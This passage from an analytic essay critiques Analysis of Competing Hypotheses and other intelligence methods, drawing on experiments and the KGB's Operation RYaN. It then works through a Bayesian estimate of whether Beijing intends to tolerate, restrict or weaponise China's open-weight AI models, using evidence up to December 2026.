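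Other experiments have been no more encouraging. Martha Whitesmith tested the version of ACH taught to British intelligence staff, using a scenario based on the case about Iraqi weapons. Karvetski and Mandel report that it did not reduce confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes) or the influence of the order in which the evidence arrived. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) found that ACH reduced confirmation bias, but only in people without professional experience of analysis, and the study had just 24 participants. *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2020) found no confirmation bias in people judging a criminal case, with or without ACH, and those given ACH seem not to have applied it properly. These studies are small, and none shows that ACH makes working analysts more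 accurate.

### Why ACH can fail

Eliminating wrong explanations doesn't lead an analyst to the right one if nobody has thought of it. Soviet engineers asked whether NASA was lying about the Shuttle's costs or telling the truth competently, which left out the possibility that NASA was honestly mistaken. A matrix from analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) with only those two columns would have ranked the lie first and made the engineers' error look rigorous. Heuer cited research showing that people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities, so he recommended brainstorming in groups. Dhami and colleagues describe tests on 27 junior engineers, in which those using ACH did not consistently produce more hypotheses than those using one of two other techniques.

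The scores are also subjective. In the version that agencies now teach, analysts score evidence against a hypothesis −1 or −2 and ignore evidence in its favour. Mandel and colleagues imagine three analysts who agree that five pieces of evidence count weakly against hypothesis A and three count more strongly against B, but who differ in how readily they give a −2. All three give A a total of −5. The first gives −2 to every piece of evidence against B, which totals −6, and prefers A. The second gives −2 only twice, scores B at −5 and finds a tie. The third never gives −2, scores B at −3 and prefers B.

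ACH also gives no guidance about evidence that comes from the same source. Karvetski and Mandel describe an experiment in which people using ACH treated two perfectly correlated facts as independent. Making the overlap more obvious strengthened this tendency. The three articles about Google DeepMind's stricter publication rules all relied on the same interviews. An analyst could easily give each article its own row in the matrix and so count the interviews three times.

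Another weakness of ACH is that it favours vague hypotheses. Heuer reasonably advised analysts not to reject deception merely because they had found no sign of it. He thought ACH would have made American agencies ask whether India was hiding preparations for its 1998 nuclear tests. But almost any observation is "consistent" with a rival hiding everything, so a hypothesis of secret state control may end up with no evidence against it.

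Probabilities can capture evidence that Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) would discard. Suppose a commercial explanation gives each of four observations a 90% probability, while a theory of hidden state control gives each 50% because it would fit the opposite observation equally well. If all four occur, and are independent under each explanation, they favour the commercial explanation by 0.9⁴ to 0.5⁴, or about 10 to 1. An analyst using ACH would mark all four observations "consistent" with both explanations and delete them from the matrix.

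### What did raise accuracy

Mandel and colleagues made the analysts' answers more accurate by adjusting them afterwards. The man could belong to only one tribe, so each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other. The researchers replaced each analyst's figures with the nearest set that added up to 100%. For example, estimates of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% total 120%, so each falls by five points. This correction cut the average error across both groups from 23 points to 15. Averaging all 50 analysts' corrected figures cut it to 9, a total reduction of 61%.

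The size of that improvement is partly misleading, because averaging random numbers reduced their error by a similar amount. Averages tend towards the middle, and a middling guess is seldom very wrong. But averaging the analysts' figures also ranked the tribes more accurately, which averaging random numbers did not, so the analysts had some knowledge to combine. Combining just three people's figures gave most of the gain. The result comes from one puzzle with one set of right answers, though earlier studies also found that combining two to five judges gives most of the benefit.

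Averaging reduces only the errors that differ from person to person. If the true probability that a government ordered a release is 10%, and three analysts who share a suspicion of that government estimate 30%, 40% and 50%, their average is still 30 points too high. Analysts who discuss the case before making their estimates are more likely to share an error. Fifty estimates from one language model would also be less useful than fifty independent ones, because they all depend on the same training.

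Teaching people to work with probabilities has had better results than teaching them ACH. Karvetski and Mandel describe an experiment in which intelligence analysts worked through eight problems, each time estimating the probabilities of two alternatives and then choosing between them. Only 53% always chose the alternative they had rated more probable. After brief training in Bayesian reasoning, the figure was 83%. The training used diagrams that showed counts of cases, much like the earlier illustration that sorted 100 companies into those that publish and those that don't.

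Training people to recognise their biases may help too. Dhami and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which one session with an interactive video game reduced bias for at least two months. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues tested training on most of one European country's national risk analysts and found that it reduced their confirmation bias. But the results for ACH show that reducing a bias doesn't necessarily lead to more correct answers.

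Prediction markets also combine judgements, by letting participants trade on the probability of an event and see the resulting price. Mandel and colleagues report a comparison by Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner (2018), in which analysts' forecasts in a classified American market were substantially more accurate than those in conventional intelligence reports on the same questions. The reports mostly expressed probabilities in words, so readers had to estimate the numbers the writers had meant, and some of the reports' apparent error may have come from those estimates.

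Agencies also teach a key-assumptions check, in which analysts list what they are taking for granted and ask what would follow if each item were false. Researchers have hardly tested it, and the tribe experiment gives little reason to think it works, since many analysts who checked their conclusions this way still got the wrong answer. The case for using it is that it takes little effort and might have helped in past failures. For example, a Soviet analyst who had written down "NASA can do the same sums as we can" might at least have asked someone to defend that assumption.

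The American standard for intelligence reports, Intelligence Community Directive 203, requires some of these habits. It dates from 2007, and a 2015 revision sets out nine rules of good practice, including that analysts must describe the quality of their sources, separate information from assumptions, consider alternatives and explain when a judgement has changed. The directive also defines terms by probability, so "likely" means 55% to 80% and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. Heuer had warned that "probably" could mean anything from 55% to 85%.

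Such ranges are still wide. A probability of 55% means odds of about 1.2 to 1, and 80% means 4 to 1, yet a reader sees "likely" in both cases. Friedman and colleagues found in a large forecasting tournament that rounding forecasts into broad categories made them less accurate. The directive also requires accurate judgements. Supervisors can see when a report is published whether it separates evidence from assumptions, but they may never learn whether it was right about a foreign leader's intentions.

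### Forecasts that resolve and intentions that don't

Intelligence analysts can be good forecasters when events eventually show who was right. The best-known test, David Mandel and Alan Barnes's 2014 paper *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports on calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. Someone who always gives the base rate will be well calibrated but show no discrimination.

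The Canadian analysts did very well on both measures. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones. The main fault was underconfidence, which was worse on harder questions and those that mattered more to policy. An agency can correct this without retraining anyone. If events its analysts rate at 75% happen 90% of the time, it can report 90% whenever they say 75%. Mandel and Barnes showed that this kind of adjustment removed much of the underconfidence.

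This record gives little assurance about judgements of intent. Forecasters find out whether they were right when the forecast date passes, and an agency can calculate a correction to its forecasts only because it knows what happened. Analysts who say that a government meant to weaken its rivals may wait decades for an archive to open. Even then the question may not be settled, as Rosato pointed out that historians still argue about Imperial Germany, so nobody can tell whether such analysts are underconfident or overconfident.

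An analyst can partly solve this by turning a claim about intent into forecasts. Someone who thinks a ministry ordered a company to publish its weights might predict that the company will publish its next model's weights too. But if the chance of this is 95% with an order and 80% without one, a correct prediction has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. Two analysts with opposite theories could therefore both earn excellent forecasting scores for years.

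Forecasts are more useful when the theories predict different things. The first analyst might predict that the company will keep publishing after it has enough chips to serve all its customers, or that officials will punish a competitor that closes its models. Analysts should write these predictions down before the events, because people can easily explain afterwards why an unexpected event fits their theory. Heuer's eighth step serves this purpose, but analysts may not use it to test themselves. In the tribe experiment, 18 people using ACH proposed 68 future signs to watch for. Of these, 22 could only have supported their conclusion, 19 could only have counted against it, and 27 could have done either.

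### Operation RYaN

The KGB's search in the 1980s for signs of a nuclear attack shows how a list of signs can mislead the people who rely on it. In May 1981 the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, told a closed conference that the United States was preparing for a nuclear first strike. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence began a joint effort, called RYaN after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack, to detect the preparations.

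Moscow gave its officers abroad lists of things to watch. In February 1983 it told the London office to count the lit windows and parked cars at government buildings outside working hours. It also asked for reports on blood-donor centres and on the price paid for blood, not realising that British donors were unpaid.

Much of what historians know about the London office comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer there who was secretly working for Britain. He said his colleagues did not expect an attack but reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them, and that their reports then increased the alarm in Moscow. He later wrote about these events and had reason to make them dramatic, but East German intelligence files opened after the Cold War confirm that the programme and its lists existed.

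The lists worked like an ACH matrix with a single column. Officers looked for evidence consistent with an attack, and no one had to say how often the same signs appeared in peacetime. Suppose a list has 30 signs, and each has a 10% chance of appearing in an ordinary month for innocent reasons, independently of the others. At least three will then appear in 59% of ordinary months. If headquarters becomes nervous and adds 30 more signs, that figure rises to 95%, so reports become more frequent even though the danger hasn't changed.

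An officer who sent no reports would also have looked lazy or unobservant, so officers in London were likely to send reports even if nothing was happening there. Headquarters could have learned from the reports only if officers had felt as free to report dark windows as lit ones.

Acting on such a list can produce more of the signs on it. In November 1983 NATO held an exercise called Able Archer, which rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons. KGB headquarters wrongly told its offices that American bases had gone on alert, and some Soviet forces in Eastern Europe raised their readiness. Leonard Perroots, an American air force general responsible for intelligence, noticed the Soviet activity and advised against raising the American alert level. If he had advised raising it, KGB officers would have had a real alert to report. Historians still disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders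 feared an attack that week.

A government worried about a rival's secret AI programme could make the same mistake with its own list of warning signs, such as large chip purchases, new data centres, laboratories that publish less, and finished models that are never released. An analyst in Beijing using this list in 2026 could have ticked every item for the United States by citing DeepMind's publication rules, the restrictions on Mythos and the ordinary growth of the industry.

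The analyst would learn more by first estimating how often each sign appears without a secret programme, by adding signs that would count against such a programme, and by applying the list to a country that nobody suspects. For example, a KGB officer who had counted lit windows in neutral Stockholm as well as in London could have estimated how many are usually lit when a government is not preparing for war.

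## What does Beijing intend for China's open-weight models? A worked assessment

On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping urged the world to share AI openly. Three months later, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on large AI models. Businesses abroad that run DeepSeek or Qwen on their own servers want to know whether they will be able to download the next version, and foreign governments want to know what Chinese leaders are trying to achieve. The public evidence up to 5 December 2026 supports only a hedged judgement. "Beijing" here means the national leadership and the central ministries, not the companies, which have their own reasons for publishing.

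### Four explanations

- **Weapon:** leaders promote open weights mainly to take customers and income from American AI companies.
- **Tolerance:** leaders like what openness does for China, and let companies publish as long as each model's risks look low. Any harm to American companies is a by-product.
- **Closure:** leaders have already decided that companies will stop publishing their strongest models, and officials are preparing the rules.
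- **Undecided:** leaders have no settled policy, and different bodies want different things.

An official could hold two of these views at once, so each explanation has to describe the main reason behind central policy. The explanations imply different responses to a Chinese model that would badly hurt OpenAI's sales but could also help criminals break into Chinese power stations. Under the weapon explanation, officials would let the company publish it. Under tolerance, they would stop this model but allow the next harmless one, and under closure they would stop both. If policy is undecided, the result would depend on which ministry acted first.

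Before DeepSeek published V4 in April 2026, a reasonable analyst might have put the weapon explanation at 10%, tolerance at 40%, closure at 15% and undecided at 35%. The weapon explanation starts low because there was no visible sign that Beijing had ordered companies to publish their models or punished those that kept them closed. The technology was new and several ministries had a claim on it, so undecided gets a much higher share.

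The figure for closure is the hardest to set. Observers have predicted a clampdown since DeepSeek's R1 appeared in January 2025, but Graham Webster, who edits Stanford's DigiChina project, warns against raising the figure on that basis. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), he points out that asking why China hasn't closed its models assumes there was good reason to expect it to. He compares the question to American scholars' habit of asking why China had not become a democracy as it grew richer.

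### What Xi said in July

Opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi first called on countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" and then to "strengthen risk-awareness and ensure that AI is secure and controllable", according to the official English text published by the Chinese Consulate General in Chicago (2026).

Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thought the order mattered, because Chinese leaders often list principles by importance. Schaefer concluded that China did not intend to retreat from open source but would regulate AI much more tightly. Webster puts less weight on the call for openness. The phrase "open source and openness" dates from a 2017 government plan, written before anyone had built a large language model, and Xi has paired development with security since at least 2014.

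Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, report that 29 countries signed up at the conference as founders of a new World AI Cooperation Organization, and that access to Chinese models is the main thing it offers developing countries. A leader addressing those delegates would have praised sharing models regardless of what the ministries were planning. The speech is slight evidence against closure only because Xi would look foolish if companies stopped publishing soon afterwards.

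Two other announcements came from the same week of publicity as the speech, so an analyst should count all three as one piece of evidence. The state planning agency issued an action plan that included promoting Chinese open models abroad. On 20 July an industry ministry official said that people had downloaded such models more than 10 billion times, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026).

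### What regulators were discussing

Ten days before the speech, Reuters reported that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreigners' access to the most advanced Chinese models. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) summarises the report. The limits might have covered both open and closed models. Officials also raised the possibility of treating the theft or leaking of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, the talks had begun in June, the commerce ministry was leading them, and they had produced no decision.

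The talks fit closure best, but there are other possible reasons for them. On 12 June the United States had blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which gave Chinese officials a fresh reason to ask whether they could do the same. They were also worried about foreign buyers. Tan (2026), in *China wants the world to use its AI*, recounts that the government had ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese-founded start-up. Schaefer thinks the deal showed regulators that they lacked the means to stop valuable technology leaving the country. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* adds that, besides downloadable weights, officials were considering whether foreign factories should make chips to Chinese designs.

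The talks also complicate the idea that the ministries were split, because the planning agency took part in them in the same month that it published the plan to promote open models abroad. Schaefer's account of the competing aims suggests that one body can want both things. In that account, Chinese models should win users without causing a disaster or giving competitors the country's best technology.

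### The releases that nobody stopped

While officials talked, companies kept publishing models. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and, by September, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 followed DeepSeek's V4. Webster infers from the releases up to August that officials evidently did not think them an unacceptable risk, since the government could have stopped them by legal or other means. Permission therefore shows only that no model had yet crossed a line, not where the line is or that officials would never enforce one.

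Even that conclusion needs a qualification, because officials can fail to stop something they have not properly considered. Schaefer noted in July that nobody had settled whether posting weights online counted as an export. K3 is the best evidence that officials chose not to act. The talks were already under way when Moonshot announced the model, the whole industry was discussing the release, and regulators had eleven days to intervene before the weights appeared.

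Webster examines what might change Chinese officials' minds. Dissidents using a downloaded model are unlikely to, because China already checks the identity of people who go online, and the best models need very expensive hardware. Cyber attacks on Chinese systems are more likely to, as is a demonstration that a model can help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, though officials might respond by demanding safeguards instead of banning publication. Officials may also feel that they have time, because if Chinese models are about six months behind American ones, the Americans should meet any new danger first.

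Zhipu's September model, GLM-5.3, weakened that reassurance about cyber attacks. It matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview at building exploits, and according to the House Committee on Homeland Security, it was the most capable open-weight model for cyber attacks that the American standards institute NIST had seen. The committee's joint report with the Select Committee on China puts the cost of removing such a model's safeguards at a few thousand dollars. The report also says that an attacker broke into several South Korean banks in late September and early October, using a Chinese-made tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Webster had written in August that a serious incident might lead Beijing to stop the most advanced releases. The proposed controls came out within weeks of the break-ins, but officials had been working on the subject since June, so the break-ins can't have started the process.

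### Readings that disagree with Webster

Cheung and Wang think Chinese support for open weights is a calculated strategy. It lets developers around the world improve Chinese models while chips are scarce, gives Chinese chipmakers something to design for, and exploits the lack of any American law against published weights. They expect Beijing to adopt tiered controls. Chen Bing, a legal scholar at Nankai University, proposed such a scheme at a court roundtable in May. Companies would only have to register basic technology, would undergo a security review for frontier technology, and would in principle never publish technology on which national security depends.

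Most of this evidence comes from scholars and company staff, who can explain why openness would suit the state without knowing why the state allows it. But the strategy they describe mostly concerns China's own needs, so it fits the tolerance explanation better than the weapon explanation. A government that values openness for these reasons would still stop a model that threatened its security.

The House committees' view is closer to the weapon explanation. Their report calls open-weight distribution a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent. It cites the State Council's instruction to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who described the approach as combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". This is evidence that parts of the state want foreigners to rely on Chinese technology, but it is weaker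 evidence of central policy. Academics who describe a policy may see more design in it than officials intended, and a government that merely tolerated openness would also have published hopes of influence.

### The October draft

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the catalogue of technologies the country bans or restricts from export. *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (Yicai Global, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the controls would work. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) adds details from a social-media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV.

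| Treatment | What it would cover |
|---|---|
| Banned | Large models trained on China's "core data", and agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work |
| Restricted | Models trained on "important data", agents above a set level of performance, and AI chip design |
| Eligible for easier licensing | Open-source AI, and models that Chinese companies run in their own data centres abroad |
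| Outside the controls | API access, apps and websites, small models on devices, and technology already public |

The CCTV-linked account also gave thresholds for large models: more than 10²⁶ training operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten for ability. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so the thresholds would have covered it if Moonshot had not already published it.

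Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the revision routine and said it was aimed at no country. Revisions are routine, and the ministry's statement on the 2025 revision lists earlier ones in 2008, 2020 and 2023. But the 2025 revision added one technology, changed one and removed three, so 40 additions are a large step. The ministry would probably have offered the same reassurance under any of the explanations, so it doesn't help to separate them.

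Two of the draft's most widely reported features don't help identify Beijing's intent either. The ministries would leave API access alone, but a government that wanted companies to stop publishing weights would still want them to sell access through their own servers, so this exemption is as consistent with closure as with any other aim. The ministries also exempted technology already in the public domain, but they had little choice, because they couldn't recall weights that thousands of people had already copied.

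The easier licensing for open-source exports is more informative. A government determined to end open publication would have had less reason to offer it than a tolerant one that wanted a way to approve harmless models. But the text leaves officials a great deal of discretion. CSET, which translated the previous version, notes that the catalogue doesn't explain how officials review applications to export restricted technology, so the same wording could lead to approval within a week or to a quiet refusal.

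Commentators disagreed about the purpose of the export controls. Catherine Thorbecke argued in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing was showing it could shut off the outflow, but was not doing so yet. Cui Fan, an economist quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), presented the controls as protection against foreigners "cherry-picking" Chinese technology. Either explanation could be true whether Beijing intends to tolerate open-weight releases, intends to end them, or has not decided.

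### What has happened since

Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day the draft came out. On 22 October the CCTV-linked account announced that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and could release models openly and license them abroad. Neither company replied to Reuters. If the announcement is accurate, officials cleared two prominent developers within six days.

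Until October, a company might have published a model before officials had formed a view on it. A company that registers before publishing has at least told the ministry what it is doing, so its release is better evidence that officials had no serious objection.

Public comments closed on 15 November, and no final catalogue had been reported by 5 December. The gap means little, because the ministries took about six months to finish the 2025 revision and nearly a year to finish the 2023 one.

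Zhipu missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that American companies' defences against distillation had held it up, and that new American limits on renting chips overseas could push it into 2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The delay is therefore weak evidence of a Chinese clampdown, even though the model's roughly 3 trillion parameters would put it over the draft's threshold. Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major models to stretch to a year or more if it loses overseas computing altogether. Fewer Chinese flagships will probably appear in early 2027 whatever the Chinese government wants. In the meantime, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, a smaller model, on 23 November.

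### Scoring the evidence

The table gives rough estimates of how likely each observation would be under each explanation. Each estimate takes the observations above it as given, which avoids counting the July talks twice, since they led to the October draft. The last column gives the largest likelihood ratio between any two explanations, which is the highest figure in the row divided by the lowest.

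| Observation | Weapon | Tolerance | Closure | Undecided | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi's speech and the publicity around it | 80% | 80% | 50% | 80% | 1.6 |
| Talks on limiting foreign access | 20% | 50% | 80% | 70% | 4 |
| Companies went on publishing, including K3 | 95% | 90% | 65% | 90% | 1.5 |
| State documents and academics describing influence abroad as an aim | 80% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.6 |
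| A draft that covers the largest models | 30% | 50% | 80% | 35% | 2.7 |
| Easier licensing for open-source exports | 80% | 70% | 25% | 50% | 3.2 |
| Two developers cleared within six days | 70% | 70% | 45% | 60% | 1.6 |
| API access left alone | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 1 |
| Published technology exempt | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 1 |
| Ministry calls the revision routine | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 1 |
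| No final catalogue by 5 December | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 1 |
| GLM-5.5 delayed | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 |

The last five rows don't discriminate, so they drop out of the calculation. They include two of the facts that reassured foreign users most.

The talks count heavily against the weapon explanation, because a government using free models to hurt American companies would have little reason to consider withholding the best ones. The draft counts somewhat against indecision, since quarrelling ministries would have struggled to agree on 40 technologies within a few months of starting talks. But officials may have reached agreement by leaving the difficult choices to whoever reviews the applications.

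Multiplying the first seven figures in each column gives 4.4% for tolerance, 2.6% for undecided, 2.0% for weapon and 1.2% for closure. Weighting these products by the starting probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 100% gives 57% for tolerance, 30% for undecided, 7% for weapon and 6% for closure.

The evidence favours tolerance over indecision only slightly, by less than two to one, because a divided government might do most of what a tolerant one would.

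### How the answer changes

| Change to the estimates | Weapon | Tolerance | Closure | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 57% | 6% | 30% |
| Weapon starts at 40% | 30% | 41% | 4% | 25% |
| Closure starts at 40% | 8% | 45% | 19% | 27% |
| Weapon means a trap that closes later | 11% | 55% | 5% | 29% |
| Easier licensing is as likely under closure as under tolerance | 6% | 52% | 15% | 27% |
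| A government planning closure hides it perfectly | 4% | 38% | 37% | 20% |

In the second and third rows, tolerance and undecided start at 25% each, and the remaining explanation starts at 10%. An analyst in Washington who starts out strongly suspecting the weapon explanation should lower its probability to 30%, which is still several times higher than the final estimate of a colleague who started at 10%.

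The fourth row takes up the House committees' argument that adopting cheap models can lead to costly dependence. If Beijing planned to make foreign users dependent and then restrict supply, the talks and the draft would be less surprising. Raising the probability of each to 40% under the weapon explanation, and cutting that of easier licensing to 50%, increases the explanation's own probability only to 11%. Such a plan should restrict supply only after users have become dependent, but American companies still have the strongest models. Restrictions would also be less effective with open weights, because users can keep running the versions they have already downloaded.

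The dispute over easier licensing matters more. A government planning closure could plausibly begin with generous exceptions to avoid alarming its own companies or driving away foreign users. If that makes easier licensing as likely under closure as under tolerance, the probability of closure rises from 6% to 15%.

### The judgement on 5 December 2026

The calculation depends most on the assumption that a government preparing to close its models would visibly change its behavior beforehand. Four rows (the speech, the continued releases, the easier licensing and the quick registrations) count against closure only because of this assumption. If all four would have happened even with closure planned, closure is about as likely as tolerance, as the last row of the table shows. Chinese ministries often prepare regulations openly, consulting companies and publishing drafts, but leaders can also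 keep a decision to themselves while the drafting goes on.

Allowing a one-in-five chance that a government preparing closure would have hidden it perfectly gives the final estimates, after rounding:

- Tolerance while the risks look low: 50%
- Undecided or divided policy: 30%
- Closure already decided: 15%
- A weapon against American companies: 5%

So there is about an 80% chance that Chinese leaders have neither resolved to end open publication of the strongest models nor adopted openness mainly to damage American companies. They could still block a particular model. Schaefer guesses at a plausible middle course, in which developers would offer a new model through their own servers at once and publish the weights only after a security review. Mark Witzke, a scholar of technology policy quoted in *China weighs open-weight AI’s security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (Shen,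 2026), thinks China may decide, as the United States did, that models close to Mythos are too dangerous to release.

An estimate of intent needs a forecast that can be checked against events. Suppose the chance that a Chinese company publishes a new model above one of the draft's thresholds by 30 June 2027 is 85% under tolerance, 80% under indecision, 30% under closure and 90% under the weapon explanation. Weighting these figures by the estimated probability of each explanation gives an overall chance of about 75%. American chip limits could prevent such a release without revealing anything about Chinese policy, so an analyst should also record why any expected model failed to appear.

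A refusal to let a company publish would be much better evidence of closure than a delay. If a known refusal is 70% likely under closure, 20% under tolerance, 25% under indecision and 2% under the weapon explanation, one refusal would raise the probability of closure from 15% to about 37%, the same as tolerance. A second would raise it to about 65% if the model had no unusual cyber or biological abilities. A final catalogue without the easier licensing for open-source exports would also be evidence of closure.

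The weapon explanation would need different evidence, such as an order to publish models, a penalty for a company that closed its models, or proof that officials had allowed the release of a model that their own security agencies considered dangerous to China. Contradictory rulings from different ministries, or a draft still unfinished at the end of 2027, would strengthen the case for indecision.

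GLM-5.5 may provide the first clear test. If Zhipu finishes it, sells access and releases the weights, officials will have allowed the release of a model well above their own threshold. If Zhipu sells access but withholds the weights, it may just want the income, as Alibaba apparently did when it held back its best Qwen model earlier in 2026. Only a statement about the licence from Zhipu or the ministry would show whether the company or the government had made that decision.
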